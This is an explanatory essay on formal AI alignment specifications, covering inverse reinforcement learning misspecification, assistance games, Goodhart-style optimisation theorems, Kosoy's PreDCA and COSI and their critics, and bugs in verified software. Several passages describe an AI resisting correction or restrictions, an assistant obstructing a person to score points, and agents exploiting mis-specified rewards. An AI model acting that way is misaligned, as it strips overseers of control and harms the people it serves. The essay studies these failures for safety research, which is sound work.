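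### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, assume a model of the human. The usual models are a person who always acts optimally and two kinds of person who act optimally apart from random noise. Real people differ measurably from all three. One might hope that a slightly wrong model would lead to only a slightly wrong reward function.

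For one kind of error the news is even better than that. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with the standard noisy models, a wrong estimate of how noisy the person is doesn't change how the inferred reward function ranks policies. (A robot deciding whether to wait at its off switch still needs a good estimate of the noise, as the example with 40% shows.)

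Skalse and Abate (2024) reported much less encouraging results in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. They proved that arbitrarily small errors of three kinds can lead to large distances.

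**Errors in the observed behaviour.** Suppose Nadia chooses between tea and coffee according to the standard noisy model and values tea 0.01 more. With a typical setting for the noise, she picks tea 50.25% of the time. If she valued coffee 0.01 more, she would pick tea 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed rate is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking. Nadia barely cares which drink she gets, but a person with a preference a hundred times stronger and a hundred times as much noise would behave identically, so the AI can't tell whether the reversed preference is trivial or important.

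**Errors in the discount rate.** Suppose a reward function gives Nadia a reward of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If her discount rate is 0.99, the later penalty counts as 990 and the two cancel, so her behavior can't reveal whether her reward function includes this term. At a rate of 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, so each visit has a net value of 10. An AI that assumes 0.99 when the true rate is 0.98 could include the term in its estimate of her reward function, believing that it makes no difference. If everything else in Nadia's life is worth about 1 per step, visits to the room would then dominate her supposed values. Estimates of how people discount the future vary by far more than 0.01.

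**Errors about how the world works.** A similar cancellation can fail if the AI is slightly wrong about the outcomes of Nadia's actions. For example, she might accept a gamble because its prizes and penalties balance at the true odds, but they wouldn't balance at slightly different odds.

These theorems concern worst cases, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the method works for nearly all the others. A designer could exclude strange terms like the one about the room, but would have to be sure of not excluding what Nadia really wants. Skalse and Abate suggest a more probabilistic analysis as future work. The theorems show that a model close to real behaviour doesn't by itself ensure that the inferred rewards are close to the real ones. Other theorems address how much harm an AI does by maximising a slightly wrong reward.

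*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. If a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, as when the expert slightly misunderstands the task, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the expert would. This is consistent with the negative results, because Skalse and Abate proved that for the standard noisy models, inference is reliable exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some nearby reward function. Designers therefore need evidence that a reward function close to the true one can explain people's mistakes.

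A model of the human can be wrong when the records it is based on omit something the person could see. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In health care, for example, a doctor's good decision may look like a poor one if the record leaves out what prompted it, and the reward inferred from that record may then be misleading. People can also change how they act as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed.

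### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a rational human, but researchers still could not solve anything like a real task.

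In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game. An assistant helps a person build a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10^400 possible goals.

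With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. Their method trains a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, then searches ahead through possible moves, much as chess programs do.

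They also had to choose a model of the human, so they recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, then compared several models with the recordings. After ten minutes, the people had completed 80% of a house. Models that only maximised reward had completed 99% or more, and a model that imitated the recordings had completed 41% because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation and planning reached 75% and predicted people's individual actions fairly well, so they used it to train the assistant.

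With this simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating an expert helper, as chatbots do in an early stage of their training, built about 3% of it.

The researchers then tested it with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how the new assistant responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed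 the others.

The experiment is good evidence that an imperfect model of the human can be enough to train a useful assistant, since recordings of five people were enough to train one that helped others. But the rest of the specification was correct. The goal was always a house from the same collection, and the scoring rule measured exactly what the participants had been asked to do. Nobody tested how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted a bridge or tried to switch it off.

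Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train language models with assistance games. The assistant and a simulated user would exchange messages, and a second model would judge the result against a task description hidden from the assistant. Fooling the user would earn no reward, so the assistant would have less reason to deceive. It would still have a reason to satisfy the judge's standards, even where they were mistaken.

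### Follow-ups in 2026

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that decides when to ask the user a question by comparing the value of the answer with the trouble of giving it. To make the test more realistic, the paper deliberately gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for near-optimal cooperation over many rounds, but the human has to follow one of them, and real people may not.

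Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a simple case in which a standard robot can't be corrected. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. In the situation they study, shape A requires the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Nadia wants A and places a block at the side. The robot assumes she is simply building the shape she wants. Someone building A would always make this move, and someone building B would make it half the time, so the move only doubles the odds of A. If the robot started out 75% sure of B, it is still 60% sure, and it finishes B. Placing the block on top instead would only strengthen its belief in B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, no move Nadia makes will stop it from building B.

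Their remedy is a robot that assumes she is choosing her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so when the block is at the side, the robot infers that she wants A. They prove that in a certain class of games this lets the human steer the robot to any of the candidate goals, whatever it believed at first.

Critics worry that such robots depend more heavily on assumptions about the human, since people may not be trying to teach at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if its model of the human is inaccurate, such a robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This is a good reason to prefer it when the main danger is an overconfident robot. The disadvantage is that a person who wants B but puts a block at the side without thinking gets A. Neither robot can build a third shape that its designers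 left off the list.

### The part the machine never doubts

In an assistance game, the only part of the specification the machine is uncertain about is θ, which represents the human's preferences. The machine interprets everything it observes using a list of possible θs, a prior over them and a model of how the human behaves, so its observations can't show it that any of these is wrong. If one is, the guarantee that the machine will defer to the human may not hold.

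The other formal specifications have fixed parts too. PreDCA's AI can revise its beliefs about who Nadia is and what she wants, but not the formula that turns her behaviour into a goal. If that formula counts a bias as a preference, more evidence of the bias will make the AI more confident that she has that preference. In Christiano's formula and QACI, the AI can improve its estimate of what the person would answer, but it can't revise the rule that identifies the person or the answer.

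Designers could make some of the fixed parts uncertain, for instance by giving the robot several models of Nadia and a prior over them. That would have prevented some of the failures above, including that of the robot that believed she was wrong 40% of the time. But the new prior is then a fixed part, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits how much uncertainty designers can add. A robot that considers every possible planner can learn nothing about what Nadia wants, so designers have to rule some out, and they can't use her behaviour to decide which.

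Christiano's formula and QACI use Nadia's considered answer, mistakes included, so they don't require separating what she wants from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on something as trivial as the order of the questions.

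## Does one small error ruin the whole plan?

Each of these proposals has a part that the AI never doubts, and the designers may get that part wrong. The complaint that PreDCA bets everything on one formalisation then becomes a full argument:

1. The plan has a single definition of what the AI should pursue.
2. That definition probably contains an error.
3. Strong optimisation enlarges errors, so even a small one leads to disaster.
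4. Nobody can correct the AI after launch.
5. Therefore the plan will probably fail.

On this argument, a formal specification is what engineers call a "single point of failure", a part that brings down the whole system when it breaks.

The plan clearly has a single definition. QACI averages over many hypotheses and Kosoy's protocol uses bargaining among possible users, but one formula sets the rules in each case. The record also suggests that an error is likely. For years Kosoy's theory implied that no world is worse than an empty one, and QACI still lacks a workable signature. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call misspecification inevitable because human preferences are vague and depend on context, whereas a learning algorithm needs an explicit function.

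Maier and colleagues also defend the premise that nobody can correct the AI. Restrictions on an agent's freedom rule out some of its highest-scoring options, so strong optimisation favours resisting those restrictions. Designers may be able to avoid this, for example by limiting how hard the AI optimises.

The premise about optimisation needs the most scrutiny, because the argument works only if the kinds of errors designers make are usually ruinous. Suppose only one in twenty such errors is ruinous. A definition with one error then fails 5% of the time, while a definition with twenty independent errors fails 64% of the time.

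### Dividing ten units

Suppose an AI divides ten units of resources between Nadia's health (a) and her friendships (b). The true value of a division is ln a + ln b, so doubling either amount always adds the same value, and the first units matter most. The best division is (5, 5). The table shows what happens if the AI maximises something else.

| What the AI maximises | Its choice (a, b) | True value |
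|---|---|---|
| ln a + ln b (the right goal) | (5, 5) | 3.22 |
| 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b | (6, 4) | 3.18 |
| 0.99 ln a + 0.01 ln b | (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 |
| ln a | b as close to 0 as possible | falls without limit |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | (10, 0) | minus infinity |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Nadia loses only 0.04. For small errors in the weights, the loss is about four times the square of the error, so with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 she would lose just 0.0004. A more powerful AI does no extra damage here, because it stops once it finds (6, 4).

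Leaving out friendship is much worse, because then the AI has no reason to stop reducing b. Moving from (9, 1) to (9.9, 0.1) raises its score by less than 0.1 but lowers ln b by 2.3. At (9.999, 0.001), the true value is −4.6.

The error in the last row is less obvious. That goal includes both goods and weights them almost equally, but it leaves out diminishing returns. The AI gains 0.02 for each unit it moves from friendship to health, so it moves them all. So designers can include everything that matters and still cause a disaster by getting the shape of the function wrong.

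### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about goals that omit some of what people want. In its model, a state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's goal depends on only some of the attributes and never changes.

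If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve one that the goal includes.

That need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when true utility must eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose. They found two conditions. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level of utility.

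"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in its goal. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. In this example, optimizing any other pair of attributes also eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

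In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that these conditions don't quite capture when optimisation does harm. One problem is that a lower limit can leave people better off even when the AI ignores something they value. If Nadia's friendships can't fall below 1, an AI that ignores them stops at (9, 1), which is worth 2.20. That is well below the best division, but if she started at (2, 2), worth 1.39, she is better off. Another problem is that compactness excludes every utility function with a floor, although an AI could clearly do great harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

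Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature omitted from the goal is above its minimum today, and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The condition holds if Nadia starts at (4, 4), which is worth 2.77, because no division that leaves her friendships at 1 is worth more than 2.20. Maximising the incomplete goal then eventually makes her worse off than doing nothing.

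Actual Balance is plausible for a short list of goals, because most people can name something missing from the list that they wouldn't give up for any amount of what's on it. But the result covers only where optimisation ends, so without further assumptions about the path, we can't tell how long things improve before they get worse.

### Goals that are almost right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, start from a more favourable position. They assume that researchers have a test that guarantees the AI's goal is close to human values, and that they release the AI only if it passes. Cross and colleagues ask whether a catastrophic goal could pass. They call a goal catastrophic if stronger optimisation drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever method of optimisation is used.

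In their smallest example, an AI controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains collide. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the collision at 1. A test that allows disagreement about a quarter of the settings would accept this AI, which then causes the crash because it rates that setting highest. With any number of possible states, a single disagreement is enough to cause a catastrophe if people don't consider any state perfect. If they do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic goal has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more, so the test can be less strict.

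In a continuous world, no test is strict enough if it lets the AI's goal differ from human values by more than a tiny tolerance in even a tiny fraction of cases. A goal could match human values everywhere except for a very thin spike in value at the worst possible state. The spike is narrow enough to pass the test, but a powerful enough optimiser finds it.

Cross and colleagues also consider goals that include every attribute people care about but trade them off differently than people would. An AI with such a goal at least moves toward the Pareto frontier, the states in which nobody could increase one attribute without reducing another. How much harm it can do depends on the worst point of that frontier. In Nadia's case the frontier is the whole line a + b = 10, including (9.9, 0.1), so bad enough weights lead to a very bad result. If neither good could exceed 7, the worst point would be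 (7, 3) or (3, 7), worth 3.04, and no choice of weights could do much damage.

These theorems show that catastrophic goals can pass the tests. They don't show that this is likely, and Cross and colleagues describe their spiked goal as "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require a prior over the goals that training might produce. A simplicity prior is the obvious choice, but it can give a particular goal almost any probability, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

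A different guarantee would rule out the worst cases. Suppose the AI's goal g differs from true value f by at most ε in every state, without exception. Let x be the state the AI chooses and y the truly best state. Then:

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI prefers x to y. People therefore lose at most 2ε, however powerful the AI is. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plain-language account of the same research, says that this kind of guarantee rules out the worst outcomes. But it also says that probably no one could provide one in practice, because changing the goal in one small region can break the guarantee.

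Some ruinous errors are also much more natural than a spike. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines reward functions that give a little credit for something useful only as a means to the real goal. In a simplified version of its example, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the agent must then spend 99 steps with no reward, so it averages 10 per step. Waiting at an intermediate state on the way to the goal is worth nothing. If the designers mistakenly reward waiting there with 50 per step, one-twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal, the agent waits there forever. People make the same mistake when they treat money or good grades as valuable in themselves, so designers might well make it too.

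### When does more optimisation start to hurt?

Many imperfect goals are useful up to a point. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which optimising a learned reward more strongly first improved and then reduced performance on a more trusted measure. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work that relates the outcome of optimisation to how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. If very large true values are more common, optimisation stays useful. As very large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

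For example, suppose plans have true values from 0 to 10. A formula scores nearly all of them to within 1 point, but it overrates one plan in a million by 100 to 1,000 points. An AI that picks the best of 100 plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering one of these overrated plans. An AI that searches ten million plans will almost certainly find several and choose the one with the biggest error. That plan will be about as good as one chosen at random if the errors are unrelated to true value, and much worse if the formula tends to overrate terrible plans.

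Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in every direction the goal doesn't constrain. They also argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since that would require comparing the formula with a true goal that nobody can write down. The second argument is stronger, because mathematicians have proved the results about extreme errors only for particular families of probability distributions, and nobody knows which family describes a real goal.

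This research supports the view that strong optimisation makes some errors ruinous and that designers usually can't tell which ones. That is alarming if the AI can't be corrected, but it doesn't establish the argument's stronger premise that any small error ruins the plan.

### Errors of content and errors of pointer

The theorems are about goals that score outcomes directly. An indirect specification has two parts that can go wrong separately. The pointer is the part of the formula that finds a person and extracts the answer. The content is the answer itself, which is the set of values the formula gives the AI.

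Yudkowsky's best-known examples of fragile values are errors of content. If designers left boredom out of a list of human values, a powerful AI might fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent experience. With an indirect specification, designers don't have to list boredom, because the person inside the formula can already feel it. Suppose Maria, QACI's user, drafts a scoring function that omits friendship. In a later week she can work out what an AI would do with it, see that her friends would disappear, and add the missing term without the designers needing to know about the mistake.

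She can't repair an error in the formula that is meant to pick out her file. If the formula picks out a simulator's message instead, her reflections have no effect on the AI, and whoever wrote the message has no reason to fix the mistake.

Maria can compensate for some errors in the rule that reads her answer. If she discovers during her week that the formula treats high scores as low and low scores as high, she can reverse the scores she writes. This works only if she knows the formula well and looks for such errors, so designers would have good reason to give her a copy and plenty of time.

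Pointer errors also vary in how much harm they do. A formula that points to Maria a day later than intended probably still points to someone with the same values. One that points to a technician gives the AI another person's values, which might be tolerable. But such errors aren't guaranteed to be small. Nadia's loss from wrong weights shrinks smoothly as the weights improve, whereas in Christiano's formula a single bit of program length can determine whether the person or an attacker sets the goal.

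The proposals differ in how many errors of content they can correct. Christiano's formula and QACI can correct any mistake that the person notices while reflecting. PreDCA has no reflection step, so a wrong inference from Nadia's diet would remain. In an assistance game, Nadia can correct the robot as they interact, but only within the possibilities its designers listed. Small errors in the robot's model of her can also have large effects.

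Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give another reason to prefer pointing over listing. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome times the number of safe outcomes the designers must supply in case the first ones can't be reached. At 20 bits each, a million outcomes would take about 2.5 megabytes, which is manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single realistic outcome, such as everything a coding agent will observe in future, might take terabytes.

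Their theorem assumes that the designers fix the goal before the agent learns about its environment, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Neither version of the second assumption holds for an indirect specification, because one person's judgement determines the value of every outcome. A short description of where to find that person could in principle replace the whole list of values.

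This escape depends entirely on the pointer. If the pointer is exactly right and the person reflects well, the goal is right everywhere, a guarantee that Cross and colleagues' tests can't provide. If it picks out something else, the goal may be wrong everywhere. Maier and colleagues doubt that this escape helps at all, because they think specifying what people would want on reflection is no easier than specifying what they want now. They are too pessimistic about content, which reflection can partly repair, but they may be right about the pointer, since a decade of work has not produced one that researchers agree is safe.

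An indirect specification therefore has fewer ways to fail than a list of values, but its remaining single point of failure is more severe.

### Multiplying the assumptions

Another version of the criticism concerns the number of assumptions rather than any particular error. PreDCA works only if five assumptions are true: a person is the kind of computation that the theory describes, the causal loop picks out the right one, no attackers survive the filter, the agency measure recovers what the user wants, and a real machine can estimate the result well enough. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are is 0.9^5, or 59%. With ten assumptions it would be 35%. To be 90% confident in a plan with five, the designers would need to be about 98% confident in each.

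This multiplication is correct only if the assumptions are independent. The plan's chance would be 90% if all five were true or false together, and 50% if no two could fail together. PreDCA's assumptions are probably positively correlated, because most of them rest on the same mathematics and evidence that Kosoy's theory describes agents correctly would support several at once. If so, the plan's chance is above 59%. Multiplying is always valid if each number is the chance that an assumption holds given that the previous ones do, but critics rarely estimate those chances.

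Some of the assumptions may also back each other up. Kosoy hopes to stop attackers both by giving up the Cartesian view and by discarding hypotheses with more than one user. If each defence had an independent 90% chance of working and either was enough, attackers would have a 1% chance of succeeding. Treating both defences as necessary would wrongly put that figure at 19%.

The same caution applies to arguments that a plan will fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) study possible routes to catastrophe. They insist that every step needs its own evidence, and they reject a single formula that multiplies the same factors for every route. The single-point-of-failure argument is also a chain of premises that each need evidence. Even if the plan certainly has only one definition, a critic who is 90% sure of each of the other three premises should be only about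 73% sure that all three are true, again assuming independence.

Defenders of formal plans can also reply that informal plans rest on just as many assumptions without stating them. Someone who trains a model on human feedback assumes that the raters can recognise good answers, that the model will behave the same way in new situations, that it isn't hiding a different goal, that words like "harmful" will keep their meaning for it, and that people will notice in time if any of this is wrong. If each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, the chances also multiply to 59%.

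This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects formal plans merely because they have many assumptions. But it doesn't make those assumptions more likely to be true, and it leaves out an advantage of informal plans. People who train a model in stages can often repair a failed assumption before it does much harm. If they fix half of the failures in time, each assumption is in effect 95% safe, and the plan's chance of success rises from 59% to 77%. A formal plan gets the same benefit from errors found before launch, as when Kosoy revised her theory in 2025. After launch, both kinds of plan lose this advantage if the AI resists correction.

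## Can a formal specification be tested before anyone relies on it?

In 2026 a critic of COSI, PreDCA's latest successor, wrote that a clean mathematical specification of alignment may exist, but that it would be very hard to be certain of having found it because unanticipated philosophical confusions could invalidate the reasoning. The critic thought very few people understood COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and her colleague Alex Appel would not "unilaterally decide" that they had specified alignment properly and then try to build a superintelligence.

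Kosoy answered on behalf of CORAL, their research group. She does hope that people will build superintelligence on COSI or something that evolves from it, but only when the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have passed extensive checks. Researchers would check them in theory by some combination of three methods:

- reducing them to a simple and intuitive core
- studying their consequences in detail, to see whether they form a coherent and convincing view
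- connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology

They would also check them in practice by building scaled-down models and studying these with interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside an AI system. Kosoy expects the theory to supply those tools too. Nobody can run the oracle test, so these checks can give only indirect evidence about how it would turn out.

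### Fewer assumptions

A short list of assumptions is easier to check, and more people can check it. An engineer who builds software with machine-checked proofs makes this case in a 2026 essay on alignment and levels of abstraction. If a specification covers several concerns, a proof may have to cover how every pair of them interacts. Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

The engineer concludes that designers should try to keep humans out of the top-level specification, because people are like an old, complicated computer system that nobody designed to be understood, which is the worst kind of thing to put in a specification. Another question in the essay is why the goal should come from individual humans in particular, when life has many layers of agents nested inside other agents.

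COSI already does this in part, since its definitions refer to agents, computations and causal loops but never to humans. This shortens the specification, but the designers then have to assume that people fit its definition of an agent. An assumption can be short and still be false, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person is a computation.

Kosoy's group has made some progress on this test. The 2025 revision freed the theory from the monotonicity principle, its least believable assumption.

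### Working out the consequences

Readers of Kosoy's 2023 agenda found several problems by working out what its definitions implied.

One of them concerned a conjecture about recovering a utility function from an agent's behaviour, which COSI must do for its user. Kosoy posted the agenda in April 2023, and the conjecture covered what should be the easiest case, an ideal agent with known starting beliefs. Suppose one policy is the best possible for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. According to the conjecture, the two must then be equivalent near every possible history, in the sense that

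U₁ = αU₂ + β

for some α above zero and some β. A change of this kind is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

A reader first suggested that squaring a utility function, or applying another transformation that kept the order of outcomes, would leave the best policy unchanged. Kosoy said it wouldn't, because such transformations change expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.5 beats an even chance of 0.8 or nothing, which is worth 0.4. After squaring, the guaranteed option is worth 0.25 and the gamble is worth 0.32.

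The reader then asked about outcomes the agent never reaches. In Go, for example, scoring an unusual position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture "obviously false" as stated. One can modify U₁ by choosing an action the ideal agent never takes and setting the utility of everything that follows it to zero. The agent still avoids that action, so its policy is ideal for both the original and the modified function, although the two aren't equivalent.

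Kosoy listed some possible fixes. Another reader argued that the conjecture would still be false even if utility functions depended only on what the agent observes. In a simplified version of that reader's example, an agent has two buttons and sees a green or a red light after each press. It is 75% sure that the first button always gives green and the second always gives red. Two possible utility functions are 1 − 1/2ⁿ and 1 − 1/3ⁿ, where n is the number of green lights before the first red one. The best policy for both is to keep pressing the first button, but no choice of α and β turns one function into the other.

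The difference would matter to an AI that can do things its user can't. Suppose the AI could offer either exactly one green light or a gamble with a 60% chance of green forever and a 40% chance of none. The single light is worth 0.5 under the first goal, which makes the gamble better, and 0.67 under the second, which makes the gamble worse. The agent's button-pressing doesn't show which option it would want.

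The reader admitted that such a simple agent would not score highly on Kosoy's measure of agency, but suspected that the problem also affects high-scoring agents, though it was hard to construct an example. The agenda now includes a note that the conjecture is false as stated and that other versions might be true.

A third reader found a problem with the agency measure. A program's score can never exceed its own length, because the program does at least as well as itself. Suppose a planner needs 150 bits for its planning method, 50 for its goal and 10 for a setting that controls how long it thinks. However well it plans, it can score at most 210, less than the 250 Nadia scored in the earlier example. Kosoy already knew about this and regards the measure as a toy. A realistic version would also count how much computation a program needs, so a short program that ran for an extremely long time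 would no longer count as simple.

Critics can also be wrong. Kosoy had written that every computable utility function is continuous, which roughly means that only finitely many events can make more than a tiny difference to its value. One reader offered a counterexample, a function that treats sequences containing the number 2 differently from sequences without one. Kosoy pointed out that no program can compute this function. Given an endless row of zeros, the program would have to stop reading at some point and answer, so it would give the same answer for a sequence with a 2 just after that point. The reader agreed and wrote out a proof of Kosoy's statement.

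These exchanges are good evidence that outsiders can test parts of the theory. But a counterexample only shows that a definition conflicts with a claim someone thought to write down. It can't show whether real people resemble the agents in the definitions.

### Evidence from other sciences

*Agent foundations*, an essay on the field that studies agents in the abstract, explains why this is hard to check. Scientists test a theory by seeing whether it predicts new observations. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which don't have to describe anything real. The field doesn't quite fit either model, but Kosoy's third theoretical check would make her work more like science.

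One of Kosoy's claims looks testable. She says that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational and change it when they learn about it, unless the stakes are too small to bother. This is part of her reply to critics, who often cite behavioural economics as evidence that people have no utility functions. She also suspects that much of that research would not replicate. Psychologists could explain a bias to people and see whether they then choose differently. If people kept making the same choices when the stakes were high, and defended them, that would count against her view.

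The theory would have to make such predictions in advance. Otherwise, someone could explain away every observation that doesn't fit as a mistake, a limit on thinking time or a conflict between several agents in one head, and would never find evidence against utility functions. Kosoy has speculated that a later version of her agency measure might treat part of a person's inner mental life as messages to and from an internal computer. But she planned to combine the theory with brain science only once it was much more mature, so this check has barely begun.

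### Scaled-down models

The closest thing to a scaled-down model so far is the first working reinforcement learner based on infra-Bayesian theory, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built for *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles only problems in which each choice stands alone and has a finite number of possible outcomes.

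The agent stores its beliefs as a short list of ways to evaluate an action, and it plans for the worst case. When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent records the value it had expected there so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. If it has an ordinary probability for everything, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should under the theory.

In an environment where some probabilities were unknowable, the agent's worst-case losses were smaller than those of standard learners. The agent also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars.

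This shows that people can turn part of the mathematics into a program that behaves as intended. It doesn't test COSI, because the agent has no user to find and no bridge transform. There also don't seem to be any interpretability tools derived from the theory yet.

A more relevant experiment would use a small simulated world containing an agent whose goal the researchers had written. They could then check whether using COSI's definitions correctly identified the agent and its goal. Even this would be difficult, since Matolcsi struggled to calculate the simplest toy example by hand.

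Some failures could not appear in a small model. For example, a model too weak to reason about simulators in other universes would pass the test, but the designers would learn very little from that about a superintelligence.

### When the proofs are right and the system is wrong

Software engineers have decades of experience proving that programs meet their specifications. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs.

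| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Unverified code connecting them to networks and disks | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved every program if the prover had crashed |
| Specifications, including one test | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

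The proofs did their job. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for protocol bugs, without finding any. In four widely used systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. (Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.)

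The specification bug that let a server repeat a request is the most relevant to alignment. The system did ignore repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers changed seven lines to remove that protection, the system still passed verification. If a network delivered a ten-dollar payment request twice, the altered system could pay twenty dollars. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, didn't include this protection. Two groups of experts had used the same technical term for different guarantees, and "aligned" is a much vaguer term than theirs.

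Most of the bugs were in code that linked the verified part to the outside world. COSI would have such a boundary too. A proof might assume that the room contains one person and no other agents, and that the camera shows what that person does. If a technician walked in, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to that room.

Fonseca and colleagues also tried two ways of testing a specification. In negative testing, they deliberately damaged a program and checked whether verification failed. Their tool randomly changed the code for ignoring repeated requests. Depending on the function, it needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to disable this protection without making verification fail. In specification checking, they used the specification to prove an absurd result, that a counter could show any number after a single operation.

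Matolcsi's arguments about torture and ice cream were a kind of specification check. Researchers could also use negative testing on COSI, by replacing the user in a toy world with a bystander and checking that the inferred goal changes. However, a formal goal can't be compared with a second, independent description of what the user wants. Software developers can compare a program with its specification, so they miss an error only if both contain matching mistakes.

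*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, a companion to the essay on abstraction levels, describes one way to catch more errors, which is to prove a whole system correct at once, from the application down to the hardware. The essay's author did this for an internet-connected lightbulb. If the compiler and the processor had relied on incompatible definitions, the overall proof would have failed. People then have to trust only the top and bottom specifications.

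For COSI, this could make the agency measure a step in a larger proof that the AI gives Nadia what she wants. A serious mistake in the measure would block the proof. But the top-level statement would need a definition of "what Nadia wants" that didn't rely on the agency measure, and COSI doesn't have one.

Some things may have no precise definition. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes the company's several years of work to formalise PDF. PDF programs all try to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. For most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were good or bad. The finished specification neither matched existing programs nor settled what they should do.

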